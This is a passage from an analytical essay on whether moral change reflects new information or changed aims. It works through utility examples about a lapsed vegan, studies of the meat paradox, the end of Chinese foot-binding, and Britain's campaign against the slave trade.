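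Suppose Marta really was vegan and now eats meat again. Her aims may be the same, but acting on them may have become harder. As a vegan, she valued a meat meal at 0.2 and a plant meal at 3, leaving disgust aside. If she then moved in with relatives who cook meat every evening, and the effort and quarrels of making a separate dinner take 3 off the value of a plant meal, it is worth nothing to her and she eats what they eat. Or she may have changed her aims a second time, so that she gives an animal's suffering a weight of 1 again and a meat meal is worth 4.2. She may instead still believe, when she thinks about it calmly, that the plant meal is better, but give in when she smells sausages, which philosophers call weakness of will. Or she may have come to doubt that pigs suffer much, so that her credence is back at 0.2.

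| Explanation of the lapse | Meat and plant meals, by her own values | After she moves out | What she would accept help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | 0.2 and 0 | Returns to plants | Cooking a separate dinner |
| Second change of aims | 4.2 and 3 | Keeps eating meat | Nothing: she sees no problem |
| Weakness of will | 0.2 and 3 | Eats meat when tempted, and regrets it | Keeping sausages out of the house |
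| Lower credence that pigs suffer | 3.8 and 3 | Keeps eating meat unless new evidence arrives | Finding out whether pigs suffer |

To test the first explanation, researchers would have to measure beforehand how hard the diet is for each person, for instance by asking vegetarians how much longer their cooking takes and how often their families object. Otherwise, one can always suppose that the diet was just hard enough to account for any lapse. If difficulty explains lapses, the people who find the diet hardest should be the most likely to lapse, and should return to it when it gets easier. If their aims have changed a second time, they should go on eating meat even then.

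Rozin and colleagues expected moral vegetarians to lapse less often than others, partly because of disgust and partly because they thought values were more stable than preferences. They did not test this. Even if moral vegetarians do lapse less often, their aims may not be more stable. Suppose a health vegetarian prefers plants by 0.5 and Marta prefers them by 2.8. An inconvenience that lowered the value of eating plants by 1 would send him back to meat but not her, although neither had changed their aims. It would be better to compare moral and health vegetarians who started with equally strong preferences for plants. If the moral group still lapsed less, that would be a reason to think moral aims are harder to change.

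Cravings could also help distinguish between the explanations. In Amato and Partridge's study, moral and health vegetarians were equally likely to have them, so if temptation alone caused lapses, the two groups should lapse about equally often. Amato and Partridge also reported that 82% of vegetarians could not imagine eating flesh again, but that figure excludes people who had already gone back to meat.

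### Thinking less of the animal on the plate

Many people like eating meat but dislike harming animals, which psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to live with it is to believe that the animals we eat think and feel little. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people adopt this belief because they want to eat meat.

They first asked 71 Australian students to rate the mental capacities of 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, and to say whether they would eat them. Among the students who weren't vegetarian (all but eight), the higher an animal's ratings for mental capacities, the less willing students tended to be to eat it, with a correlation of −0.42. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) This result fits the learning account, since people who believe that an animal has a rich mental life may choose not to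 eat it for that reason.

The second experiment is more of a problem for that account. Sixty-six meat-eating students each saw a picture of a cow and a picture of a sheep, both standing in grass. They read that one animal would be moved to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing, while the other would be killed at a slaughterhouse and butchered for supermarkets. They then rated each animal's capacity for pain, fear, planning and a dozen other mental states from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the one bound for slaughter.

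A farmer's intention to sell a sheep for meat is no evidence about what the sheep can feel, and the students already knew that people eat sheep. Someone who revised her beliefs by conditioning on evidence would have given both animals the same rating, apart from any real difference between cows and sheep, which the experiment balanced out. In a third experiment, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less of a mind to animals used for food, and this made them feel less bad. Expecting to eat meat therefore affected what people believed about animals, whereas on the learning account Marta's beliefs about pigs determine what she eats.

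Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two experiments, but not the third, with 959 American meat-eaters. The correlation across animals was −0.45, close to the original. In the second experiment, the grazing animal averaged 4.81 and the one bound for slaughter 4.66, a slightly smaller difference than in the original relative to how much the ratings varied. In both versions, participants always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, so neither study rules out that some or all of the difference comes from people giving lower ratings the second time.

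Even if the whole difference is real, a drop of 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 7 is only 2.5% of the scale. If we treat that as a drop of 0.025 in a person's credence that an animal suffers, then among people with Marta's values it would change the choice only of those whose credence was just above one third. But this was the effect of reading one short paragraph, and people eat meat for years. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, found that eating a little dried beef, rather than nuts, made people see less of an obligation to show concern for animals.

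Another result from the replication bears on the learning account. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of animals, those who generally rated animals' minds more highly were hardly less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06). The relationship would probably be stronger if beliefs about minds had much influence on diet, but the study excluded vegetarians, whose beliefs would have had the most effect.

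It is less clear that people lower their opinion of animals to spare themselves guilt. Piazza's *Why People Love Animals Yet Continue to Eat Them* describes an experiment in which participants read about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less capable of suffering than those who read only about its biology. This happened even when the local people only collected kangaroos that a storm had killed. The participants presumably had no plans to eat tree kangaroo, so they had no guilt of their own to avoid. They may have inferred that people wouldn't eat an animal that suffered much, which would be a kind of learning, though not a very reliable one. Or perhaps thinking of an animal as food is enough to make people notice its mind less.

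In another experiment that Piazza reports, he and Steve Loughnan had meat-eaters read about pigs, tapirs (which their society doesn't eat) or an invented animal, the trablan. Some read that the animal outperformed dogs at certain tasks, others that dogs outperformed it. All then read about people mistreating and slaughtering the animal. Participants judged this treatment worse if the tapirs or trablans were intelligent, but intelligence made no difference for pigs. Yet those who read that pigs were clever believed it, and their ratings of pigs' intelligence were as high as those given to clever tapirs and trablans.

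These people had accepted the information, so their mistake, if they made one, was not using it. A single fixed weight on intelligence can't explain why intelligence counted for tapirs but not for pigs. One could add a separate weight for each species, but then the function would fit whatever people happen to say. Participants may also have already made up their minds about pigs, while their first opinions about trablans were easy to influence. Researchers could check this by running the same experiment in a country where people eat tapirs but not pigs.

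### Declining to find out

People can also keep eating meat by not looking into where it came from. Piazza cites evidence that consumers actively avoid information that might interfere with what they want to buy. He also describes a study by Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle, who showed people chicken that was whole but headless, cut into parts, or minced. Whole chickens made people think more about the animal, feel more empathy for it, and find the meat less appetising. Everyone already knows that chicken meat comes from chickens, so this looks like an effect of attention, and buying it minced is a way to avoid thinking about the animal.

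People who could learn about farms without giving anything up change the channel instead. This is hard to explain on the fixed-objective account, under which knowing for certain whether animals suffer was worth 0.8 to Marta last year.

The usual reply is to count guilt as a loss of utility. Suppose that if Marta found out that animals suffer, she would feel guilty about the meat she had already eaten, and this would lower her utility by 5. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that they do, so guilt lowers her expected utility from finding out by 1, from 4.6 to 3.6. That is less than the 3.8 she gets by remaining ignorant, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 in utility to avoid finding out, even though her aims stay fixed.

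This reply works only if Marta feels little guilt about a one-in-five chance that she has done something terrible. If her guilt is instead proportional to her credence, she already feels a fifth of the full amount, which lowers the value of ignorance to 3.8 − 1 = 2.8. Finding out is still worth 3.6 after subtracting an average guilt of 1, because she would feel either all of the guilt or none. Information is therefore worth 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8 to her, as before. Many people probably do feel little guilt at such odds, but that is a claim about psychology, which researchers could check by asking people how guilty they feel at different levels of suspicion.

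Reading a report on pig farming also takes effort, which explains why Marta never gets round to it. But effort doesn't explain why she would leave the room when a documentary on the subject comes on, since staying in her chair would be easier.

A further test would show whether she cares about the animals or only about her own guilt. Suppose her supermarket offered, for a small extra charge, to inspect its suppliers and drop any whose animals suffered, without telling her what it found. She would then learn nothing that made her feel guilty about the past. If she cares about animals as the learning version assumes, meat guaranteed free of suffering is worth 1.2 more to her than ordinary meat, so she should be willing to pay up to that much extra. If she minds only the guilt, the service is worth nothing to her, because she already avoids guilt by not knowing how the animals were treated.

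Looking away also fits the changed-objective account. If Marta knows that pigs suffer but hardly minds, she has a reason not to watch a film that would make her care. One could test this explanation by offering her the same facts as a page of figures. She should not object to the figures if she refuses the film because it might change what she cares about, but she should refuse both if she is avoiding guilt.

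Her avoidance may be evidence that she cared about animals all along, since someone who didn't mind what happens to pigs would find a film about them boring rather than painful.

However, guilt cannot reconcile the learning account with the experiments on animals' minds. A person with fixed aims may choose what evidence to look at, but once she has seen it, she should update her beliefs by conditioning on it. If she lowers her opinion of a sheep's mind because that makes lamb easier to eat, she is using her belief to make herself comfortable. One can still describe her as optimising a fixed function that includes comfort, but one can no longer explain her diet by the same aims and better information, because her aims have distorted her beliefs.

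### When the diet changes first

If wanting to eat meat lowers people's opinion of animals, giving up meat for reasons other than concern for animals might raise it again. Some evidence suggests that concern often follows the change of diet. In the study by Rozin and colleagues, 59% of respondents said they now avoided meat because it increases animals' suffering, but only 22% gave this as an initial reason. The gap was wider for the claim that meat wastes resources in a world where people are starving, which was a current reason for 61% and an initial reason for 6%. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they depend on people's memories of their own motives.

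Nick Fox and Katie Ward found a similar pattern in a 2008 interview study of vegetarians on an international message board, 33 of whom answered their questions. Most had started because of their health or the treatment of animals. Many also cared about the environment, but only one gave it as a primary reason for becoming vegetarian. Fox and Ward suggest that people often add reasons over time, and that the new reasons help them keep to their diet or make it stricter.

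Suppose Marta had stopped eating meat because of her cholesterol. With a credence of 0.2 that animals suffer, she valued a meat meal at 3.8. If worry about her health lowered that by 1, to 2.8, the meal was worth slightly less to her than a plant meal. Now that she no longer eats pigs, she has nothing to gain from thinking them dull. She reconsiders what she has known about them for years, and her credence rises to 0.8. If her doctor then tells her that her cholesterol was never a problem, a meat meal is worth only 0.2 to her, and she keeps eating plants for the animals' sake.

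In this version, her concern for animals never changed, but her appetite had kept her from applying it. The diet might instead have brought her vegan friends whose concerns she gradually adopted. Researchers could ask people who are about to give up meat for their health whether they would eat an animal they *knew* had suffered, then ask again a year later. Those who refuse both times had the concern before the diet, while those who accept at first and later refuse probably acquired it.

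Beliefs that change after a person's diet does aren't necessarily more accurate, because vegetarians also have something to protect. Rozin's team asked people whether they avoided meat because eating it makes them more aggressive, makes them behave more like animals, or worsens their character. On average, those who had started for moral reasons were neutral about these claims, while those who had started for their health disagreed. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that vegetarians and vegans may be motivated to attribute more of a mind to farm animals than to other animals. If they are, some of the increase in Marta's credence could come from wanting to believe that her sacrifice was worthwhile.

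## The end of foot-binding in China

Students and vegetarians change their habits one person at a time, but sometimes a whole society gives up a practice that almost everyone followed. For centuries, Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, starting when the girls were about five to eight years old. A mother bent the four smaller toes of each foot under the sole, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. After some years the foot was about four inches long, and walking was difficult. Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died from it. Some families used a milder form that left the arch unbroken, so that a girl could unbind her feet later.

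Foot-binding probably began among dancers at the imperial court around the tenth or eleventh century, then spread to the upper classes and eventually to peasants. In 1835, between 50% and 80% of women had bound feet, depending on the district. The Manchu emperors banned the custom in 1665 and 1847, but both bans failed.

Foot-binding ended quickly in many places. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet but none of those born after 1919 did, according to figures quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*. *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that the share of adult women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920, so many women must have unbound their feet. Other areas were decades behind. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues, 2012) draws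 on interviews with 7,314 elderly women from inland villages. In each of ten counties in Sichuan, families had bound the feet of at least 40% of the girls born between 1920 and 1924. In Luliang, in Yunnan, the figure was over 80% even for girls born in the early 1940s.

### A custom no family could drop alone

Mackie starts from the reason that Chinese families themselves gave for binding, which was to secure a proper marriage. He argues that foot-binding was a convention, like driving on the left, which is worth following only because other people follow it. A simplified version of his argument needs two numbers. Let a good match be worth 10 to a girl's family, and let binding her feet cost 4 in pain, danger and lost work. Her chance of a good match equals the share of families that want brides like her, and families that bind their daughters' feet also want brides with bound feet for their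 sons. If s is the share of families that bind, then

EU(bind) = 10s − 4

EU(natural feet) = 10(1 − s)

| Share of families that bind | Binding | Natural feet | Better choice for one family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 | Bind |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | Bind |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | Natural feet |
| 0% | −4 | 10 | Natural feet |

Every family would be better off if nobody bound their daughters' feet, since each would get a payoff of 10 instead of 6. But a family that stops while all the others continue drops from 6 to 0. This may be why the bans failed. While everyone binds, a penalty gives a family reason to stop only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is more than 6.

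The reformers' most effective idea was a double pledge. Members of a natural-foot society promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Without the promise about sons, the members' daughters would have had nobody to marry. Suppose that 31% of families sign. The share that binds falls to 69%, so natural feet are worth 3.1 and binding 2.9. Other families then have a reason to stop binding, and each one that stops makes natural feet more valuable, until nobody binds. Parents still value a good match at 10 and put the harm of binding at 4.

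In this game, the first families to sign get 3.1, down from 6, until others follow. They do better in Mackie's own model, because a girl needs only one husband and a fairly small group can provide one. The missionaries who founded the first society in 1874 recruited their own converts, whose children could marry each other.

Reformers also campaigned against the practice by explaining its harms and pointing out that the rest of the world did without it. In the game, parents do better by binding only when s is above (10 + c)/20, where c is how much they count its harms against it. If a campaign raises c from 4 to 6, the threshold rises from 70% to 80%, and just over 20% of families need to sign instead of just over 30%. If c is above 10, parents stop whatever their neighbours do. However, c could rise because parents learn that binding does more damage than they thought, or because they come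 to care more about their daughters' pain. As with Marta's dinners, their behaviour would be the same in both cases. Mackie also allows that the people who start such a movement may think the practice far more evil than the average person does. So even if most parents' aims stayed the same, the founders' aims may have been different.

There is good evidence that people would have welcomed the end of foot-binding, which is one of the three tests for a fixed objective. The missionary Justus Doolittle wrote in 1865 that some Chinese thought the custom useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly. Mackie reports a similar conflict among Somali students in 1980 over female genital cutting, which he thinks persists for the same reason. Of 70 women, 60% wanted to abolish it and 66% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least a quarter must have held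 both positions. Mackie told UC San Diego, in *It Takes a Village or 10*, that such parents "do it because they love their daughters", and he expects that love to lead them to stop. In 1998, he learned that villages in Senegal had invented the same kind of pledge against genital cutting without having heard of his theory. He judged that it had clearly succeeded in one of them, Malicounda.

Mackie also argues that general modernisation came too late to explain the end of foot-binding. The practice collapsed in Chinese cities between about 1895 and 1912, but in a later survey of city-dwellers, parents had still arranged 54% of the marriages between 1900 and 1938.

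### Marriage in the villages

The marriage explanation fits the villages less well. Of the women Brown and her colleagues studied, 99% married, although only 66% of those married by the end of 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside Sichuan, women whose feet were still bound when they married were no more likely than other women to join a richer household, on the researchers' overall measure. That measure was crude. It recorded only whether a household owned any land, a house and a draft animal, so it would miss a larger farm or a kinder mother-in-law. Still, if parents bound their daughters' feet to get them a richer husband, they seem to have been mistaken in most regions.

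People can pursue a constant aim while acting on a mistaken belief. Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that mothers probably thought a better marriage would mean their daughters could eat regularly. Mackie calls a belief like this a trap when testing it is too risky, as it would be for a mother who had to gamble with her own daughter's future. But by the time of the survey, many girls had natural feet and nearly all of them found husbands, so families could learn from their neighbours at no risk.

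The belief that natural feet hurt a woman's chances of marriage also outlasted the custom. Many women who had unbound their feet remembered their mothers warning them that they would probably never marry. If mothers still believed this, a change in that belief can't be why families stopped binding.

The pledges also did not reach many villagers. The largest Chinese society eventually had 300,000 members, in a country of about 450 million people. Mackie argues that marriage markets were local and overlapped, so a cluster of members could lead one town to abandon foot-binding, and its families would then influence the next town. When the anthropologist Hill Gates told him that the village women she had interviewed almost never recalled any campaign, he replied that the societies and the urban elite could have influenced villages indirectly. This is possible, but the pledges are a much better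 explanation for the end of foot-binding in the cities, where the societies were active.

### Handwork and factory yarn

Gates and her fellow anthropologist Laurel Bossen link foot-binding to girls' work. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Bossen and Gates, 2017), they quote a woman from Shaanxi whose mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven and told her that otherwise no family would want her. Her mother then made her walk home and sit down to spin. Neighbours brought her cotton and paid for the thread in money or steamed bread. On Bossen and Gates's account, binding kept young girls sitting at work that earned something for the household. When railways and better roads brought cheap factory yarn and cloth to village markets, this work lost its value, and families no longer had a reason to bind their daughters' feet.

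Stigler and Becker recommended this kind of explanation, in which a price changes and tastes stay the same. It leaves the parents' objective fixed, but that objective is household income as well as, or instead of, the daughter's future. The two can conflict. Brown and her colleagues describe a woman from Hubei whom they call Ms Wang. Her mother died when she was six or seven, and an uncle bound her feet soon afterwards. She became such a good spinner and weaver that she may have been her family's main source of cash. At 83 she still resented that her relatives had not arranged a marriage for her until she was 24, about six years later than usual, and had then chosen a much poorer household.

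The best statistical evidence comes from Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*. After adjusting for factors such as birth year, county and family wealth, they estimated that girls who did handwork for sale, wages or barter were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as girls who did not. In Sichuan, which they analysed separately, the figure was only 1.05. The larger estimate was less secure, because it narrowly lost statistical significance when they repeatedly resampled the data. Women who had heard of a ban on foot-binding as girls were no less likely to have had their feet bound.

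Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips think that cheap factory goods, which undercut handwork, explain why the custom ended at such different times in different counties. Some women remembered raw cotton selling for more than the thread they could spin from it. But the roads that brought factory yarn also brought officials, city fashions and news of who was marrying whom, so the pattern doesn't rule out other explanations. Girls with bound feet also spun no more cotton per day than other girls, which is a difficulty for the handwork explanation. Binding may have made them start younger or kept them from running off. Or perhaps families were more willing to bind a girl's feet when she could earn money sitting down, because they lost less of her work.

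That last possibility is close to Mackie's own view that the two explanations complement each other, and it fits easily into the game. Suppose that binding lowers a family's payoff by 7 through pain, danger and lost field work, but the girl's spinning adds 3, so the net loss is 4. Once factory yarn makes her thread worthless, the loss is 7 and the threshold rises from 70% to 85%. In a village where 80% of families bind, natural feet now give the higher payoff (2 against 1), although nobody has signed a pledge. Parents can stop even if they still believe that most families prefer bound feet, unless they think that more than 85% insist on them.

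### National honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives a third explanation, honour, in *The Honor Code* (2010). He told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that it helps bring about large moral changes by making people care how they look to others. His central figure is the reformer Kang Youwei, who with others persuaded the emperor to ban foot-binding in 1898, after foreign powers had repeatedly humiliated China. Kang wrote, "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding." The court soon withdrew the ban but later reinstated it, and the new republic issued its own in 1912.

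Sharon Krause (2011), reviewing *The Honor Code*, objects that Appiah's account of China is about reputation. She thinks a person of honour also wants to deserve her own respect by living up to a principle, and she finds almost nothing about such a principle in his account.

Her distinction bears on whether the reformers' objective changed. If Kang had always wanted other nations to respect China, and saw that the nations he now had to impress despised foot-binding, then he was pursuing an old aim with new information. If he came to think that a decent country does not cripple its girls, whatever foreigners think, he may have acquired a new aim or made an old one more definite. One test of which case applies is whether he would have dropped his campaign if Europeans had admired small feet. Kang mentioned the girls' suffering, but according to Krause his main concern was China's reputation.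 He and his allies also argued that binding weakened China economically by reducing the work women could do, which again appeals to an existing aim.

Honour probably explains the end of foot-binding better among educated families than among villagers. In the counties outside Sichuan, women whose mothers had some schooling were less likely to have had bound feet. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips accept that ideas about modern life, or even the bans, may have influenced the small upper class. But villagers kept binding for decades after Kang's appeal, whether or not their daughters had heard of a ban, which suggests that national embarrassment meant little to them.

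Honour may also explain how the pledges got started. According to another review of *The Honor Code*, the societies recruited high-ranking families, so that upper-class boys grew up ready to marry upper-class girls with natural feet. A family that signed early risked its daughters' marriage prospects, and would have been more willing to take that risk if signing brought respect.

### Condemning the practice for its own sake

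Changed circumstances could explain most of the end of foot-binding, though from outside it looks like a moral awakening. Parents who wanted their daughters to marry well, or their households to have enough food, had reason to bind their daughters' feet under one set of conditions and to stop under another. On that explanation, they would also have had reason to start again if the old conditions returned.

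Few Chinese parents today would bind a daughter's feet, however many families demanded it. In the game, this means the harm of binding now subtracts more than 10 from their payoff. Neither a pledge nor cheap yarn explains why they would refuse even if binding benefited the family.

Some people objected to foot-binding long before it ended. In the thirteenth century, the scholar Che Ruoshui complained that little girls who had done nothing wrong were made to suffer endless pain for no purpose he could see. Of 3,302 women in Sichuan who described their attitude to having their feet bound, 44% said they had resisted and only 20% said they had agreed. One of them, whom Brown and her colleagues call Ms Xu, fought her mother over it until she was fifteen, and her father was furious that the women of the family were crippling her. Perhaps parents always hated hurting their daughters but thought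 a good marriage mattered more. Once binding brought no advantage, they had no reason to play down the harm, just as some people think better of animals after they stop eating them.

Most of the mothers who bound their daughters' feet had had their own feet bound. They knew how much it hurt and still thought it worth doing, so later generations can't have come to condemn it simply by learning that it was painful. Those generations may have learned what other harm it did, which was hard to see while nearly every woman had bound feet. Or they may have come to believe that no marriage could justify doing this to a child, which would be a change in what they fundamentally cared about.

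The reformers' arguments don't fully account for that belief either. Kang's ally Liang Qichao portrayed women with bound feet as parasites, and many of the women Brown and her colleagues met had absorbed the idea. Some who had spent their girlhood spinning said they had never worked. To condemn foot-binding as cruel, people had to see these women as its victims, whereas Liang had seen them as a burden on the nation.

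## Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is harder to explain by what people already wanted for themselves than the end of foot-binding is. Parents who gave up foot-binding spared their own daughters, but the slave trade hurt strangers thousands of miles away and made many Britons rich.

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried just over half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. In 1787, campaigners in London founded a committee to end the trade. The Quakers, a small Protestant group known for opposing war, formed the core of the movement. In 1791 and 1792, the campaign sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords blocked it, and war with revolutionary France then made conservatives afraid of reform in general. Parliament banned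 the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed an Act to free the slaves in the British West Indies, which gave their owners £20 million in compensation and required the slaves to keep working as "apprentices" for several years. Public pressure ended the apprenticeships early, in 1838.

Traders from other countries continued to ship slaves, so the Royal Navy kept a squadron off West Africa from 1819 to 1869 to intercept them. In 1850 Britain fought a short undeclared war to make Brazil stop importing slaves. The Atlantic trade ended in 1867, when Cuba banned further imports.

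### What abolition cost

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery had helped build British industry, but that the sugar islands were in decline by the time of abolition and British capitalism was better off without them. On this view, Britain pursued profit throughout, and only what was profitable changed. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher argued that slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that the public forced the government to act against the country's economic interests.

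*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) gives figures that support Drescher. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and their share was rising. In the 35 years after Britain stopped importing slaves, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

Kaufmann and Pape regard the idea of decline as discredited, but *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) revives it. Using sugar prices and estimated slave prices from the Jamaica Archives, it argues that overproduction had caused a financial crisis among planters just before abolition. But planters opposed the ban, even though a glut of sugar might have given them a reason to want fewer slaves imported. An industry can also remain valuable to the country through a few bad years. After a decade of debate, a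 reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis but could have distinguished more clearly between the colonies' profits and their structural weaknesses.

Williams also claimed that by the nineteenth century British industry no longer needed slavery, and the economic historian Gavin Wright (2020) defends this neglected part of his thesis. This claim is compatible with Drescher's view, since a country can profit from something it doesn't need. It may help explain why Britain could afford abolition, but not why Britain chose it.

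Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost British society an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 people died in it. The percentage includes both government spending and what Britons lost by giving up the slave trade and slave labour while other countries kept both.

| Source of loss | Share of national income (yearly average) |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55% |
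| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |
| Total as printed | 1.78% |

The lines add up to 1.95%, which exceeds the printed total by exactly the figure for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left that figure out because the line for the slave trade already covers goods sold there. Government spending, including compensation, comes to only 0.14%. Much of the compensation went to planters living in England, so it moved money from some Britons to others.

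Most of the estimate is lost business, and the article doesn't show how Kaufmann and Pape calculated it. Merchants who lose one market can usually use their ships and money elsewhere. If they replaced half the income they lost from the slave trade, West Indian exports and sugar shipping, the total would fall to about 1.1%. That would still be nearly five times the share of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid (aid that the recipient may spend anywhere) between 1975 and 1996.

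Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, protecting sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Some members of Parliament tried to end the naval patrols. Gwee and Tan studied the votes on this and found that support for the patrols came mainly from principled opposition to the slave trade, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

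Abolitionists had also made hopeful predictions that proved wrong. They expected planters to treat slaves better once they could no longer import more, other countries to follow Britain's example, and free workers to grow sugar as cheaply as slaves did. If their opposition to slavery had depended on these beliefs, it should have weakened as each prediction failed. Instead, they demanded emancipation and more naval action, and in 1841 they helped to bring down a government that wanted to let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms. But the public would pay only so much, and in 1846 Parliament agreed to equal terms for slave-grown sugar, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. Britain still never restored slavery, unlike France, which abolished it in the 1790s and brought it back in 1802.

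### Old aims behind the campaign

Sympathy for distant people explains less of the campaign than one might expect. According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons had long regarded slavery as immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone organised against it before the 1780s. The movement drew its core support from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and had fewer legal rights as a result. Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system. Many also believed that God punishes whole nations for their sins, and took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of his anger. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen explained the war with France the same way.

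Such a belief could make the losses from abolition look small. Suppose that a Dissenter values the nation's survival at 100 and puts the nation's loss from abolition at 2. He should support abolition if he thinks it would lower the chance of national ruin by more than 2 percentage points. A lost war could have led him to support it by making him more confident that God was angry, even if his fundamental aims stayed the same and he cared little about Africans.

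But fear of punishment can't explain why Dissenters thought slavery was a sin in the first place. In 1774, before Britain lost its colonies, John Wesley, the leader of the Methodists, wrote that slave-holding was contrary to natural justice, and that it would be better to leave the islands uncultivated forever than to farm them with slaves. Dissenters accepted Africans as children of God, but they knew little about African cultures and wanted to turn freed people into pious Christians and docile workers.

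Most of the politicians who voted for abolition didn't need new aims either. In the early 1800s, about thirty members of the House of Commons opposed the slave trade out of religious conviction and a similar number reliably defended it, so the other members decided the matter. Abolition let conservatives look responsive to public opinion without giving up any power at home. For their Whig rivals, it was the reform that met the least resistance. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which politicians with ordinary aims support a moral cause for the credit it brings them. After 1832, when Parliament gave the vote to more of the middle class, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate and often determined which party governed.

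It is therefore hard to say whose objective British policy served. Suppose 45 voters out of 100 always back one party, 45 always back the other, and 10 vote for whichever does more against slavery. Both parties then have reason to oppose slavery. If those 10 have only just gained the vote, policy may change without anyone's beliefs or desires changing. Average opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, when older people die and younger people with other views replace them. To find out whether a society's aims changed, we have to look at who was in it and how much influence each person had.

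None of this explains why the campaign began when it did. In *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown (2006) traces its start to the American Revolution. During the quarrel over independence, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown points out that people don't blame each other for something they think is acceptable, so both sides must already have had doubts about slavery. Until then, the empire's elite had kept quiet about it because nearly everyone except the slaves benefited. After the war, opposing the slave trade offered Britons a way to restore what Brown calls their moral capital. Appiah gives honour a similar role in ending foot-binding.

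Brown emphasises the gap between holding a value and acting on it. Many people who heard about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. The online essay *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* likewise suggests that people regularly do wrong knowingly, rather than because they hold false moral views. Campaigners concentrated on showing people what they already knew but preferred not to think about. One of their most widely copied images was a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. In Dietrich and List's model, such a picture could change people's choices by causing a property they already knew about to motivate them. The diagram also gave new information to anyone who had never pictured the inside of a slave ship.

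Other changes are easier to classify. An old defence of slavery held that slaves were prisoners from just wars, whose captors had spared their lives. In the second half of the eighteenth century, critics increasingly dismissed this as a convenient fiction, and a person could stop believing it and turn against slavery without changing their aims. But Brown thinks people also began to value intense feeling, which they had previously tried to control. That could have changed what they cared about.

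Brown believes that nearly every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them. Quakers first gave up slaveholding partly to reinforce their identity as a community. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important campaigner in England, was in his twenties and hoped to make a name for himself. So a good deal of the campaign's energy came from aims that had nothing to do with slaves, though Brown doesn't think this made the campaigners insincere.

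Brown also thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's introduction to an interview with him, people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but a lasting movement against it arose only once. The main evidence comes from the thousands of years before 1787, because Britain later used its power to spread abolition, leaving other countries little chance to arrive at it independently. If Brown is right, any theory that makes the end of slavery look inevitable is probably wrong.

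### Five theories of moral change

Philosophers often use the end of slavery to test theories of how morality changes. Such a theory should specify which goal stayed constant, who was pursuing it, and whether anyone could have predicted which way people's views would move.

Michele Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, argues that people's moral beliefs improve when they gain a deeper grasp of moral concepts they already have, and that their practices improve when they act on it. On this view, Britons already had the concept of liberty, and those who thought harder about it would have seen that it ruled out slavery. Marta might work out what her objection to cruelty requires in a similar way. This fits the fixed-objective account if liberty had ruled out slavery all along. But planters also appealed to an established concept, the right to property, and Parliament took it seriously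 enough to pay them £20 million. Someone in 1750 who knew that Britons valued both liberty and property could not have used Moody-Adams's theory to predict which would prevail.

*The dynamics of moral progress* objects that such changes result mainly from shifts in people's social and economic conditions and in what they are able to know. The history supports this objection, since some people had recognised that slavery was wrong decades before the campaign. Moody-Adams can reply that people often choose not to see what they could easily see. That may be true of eighteenth-century Britons, but it would not explain why this changed in the 1780s.

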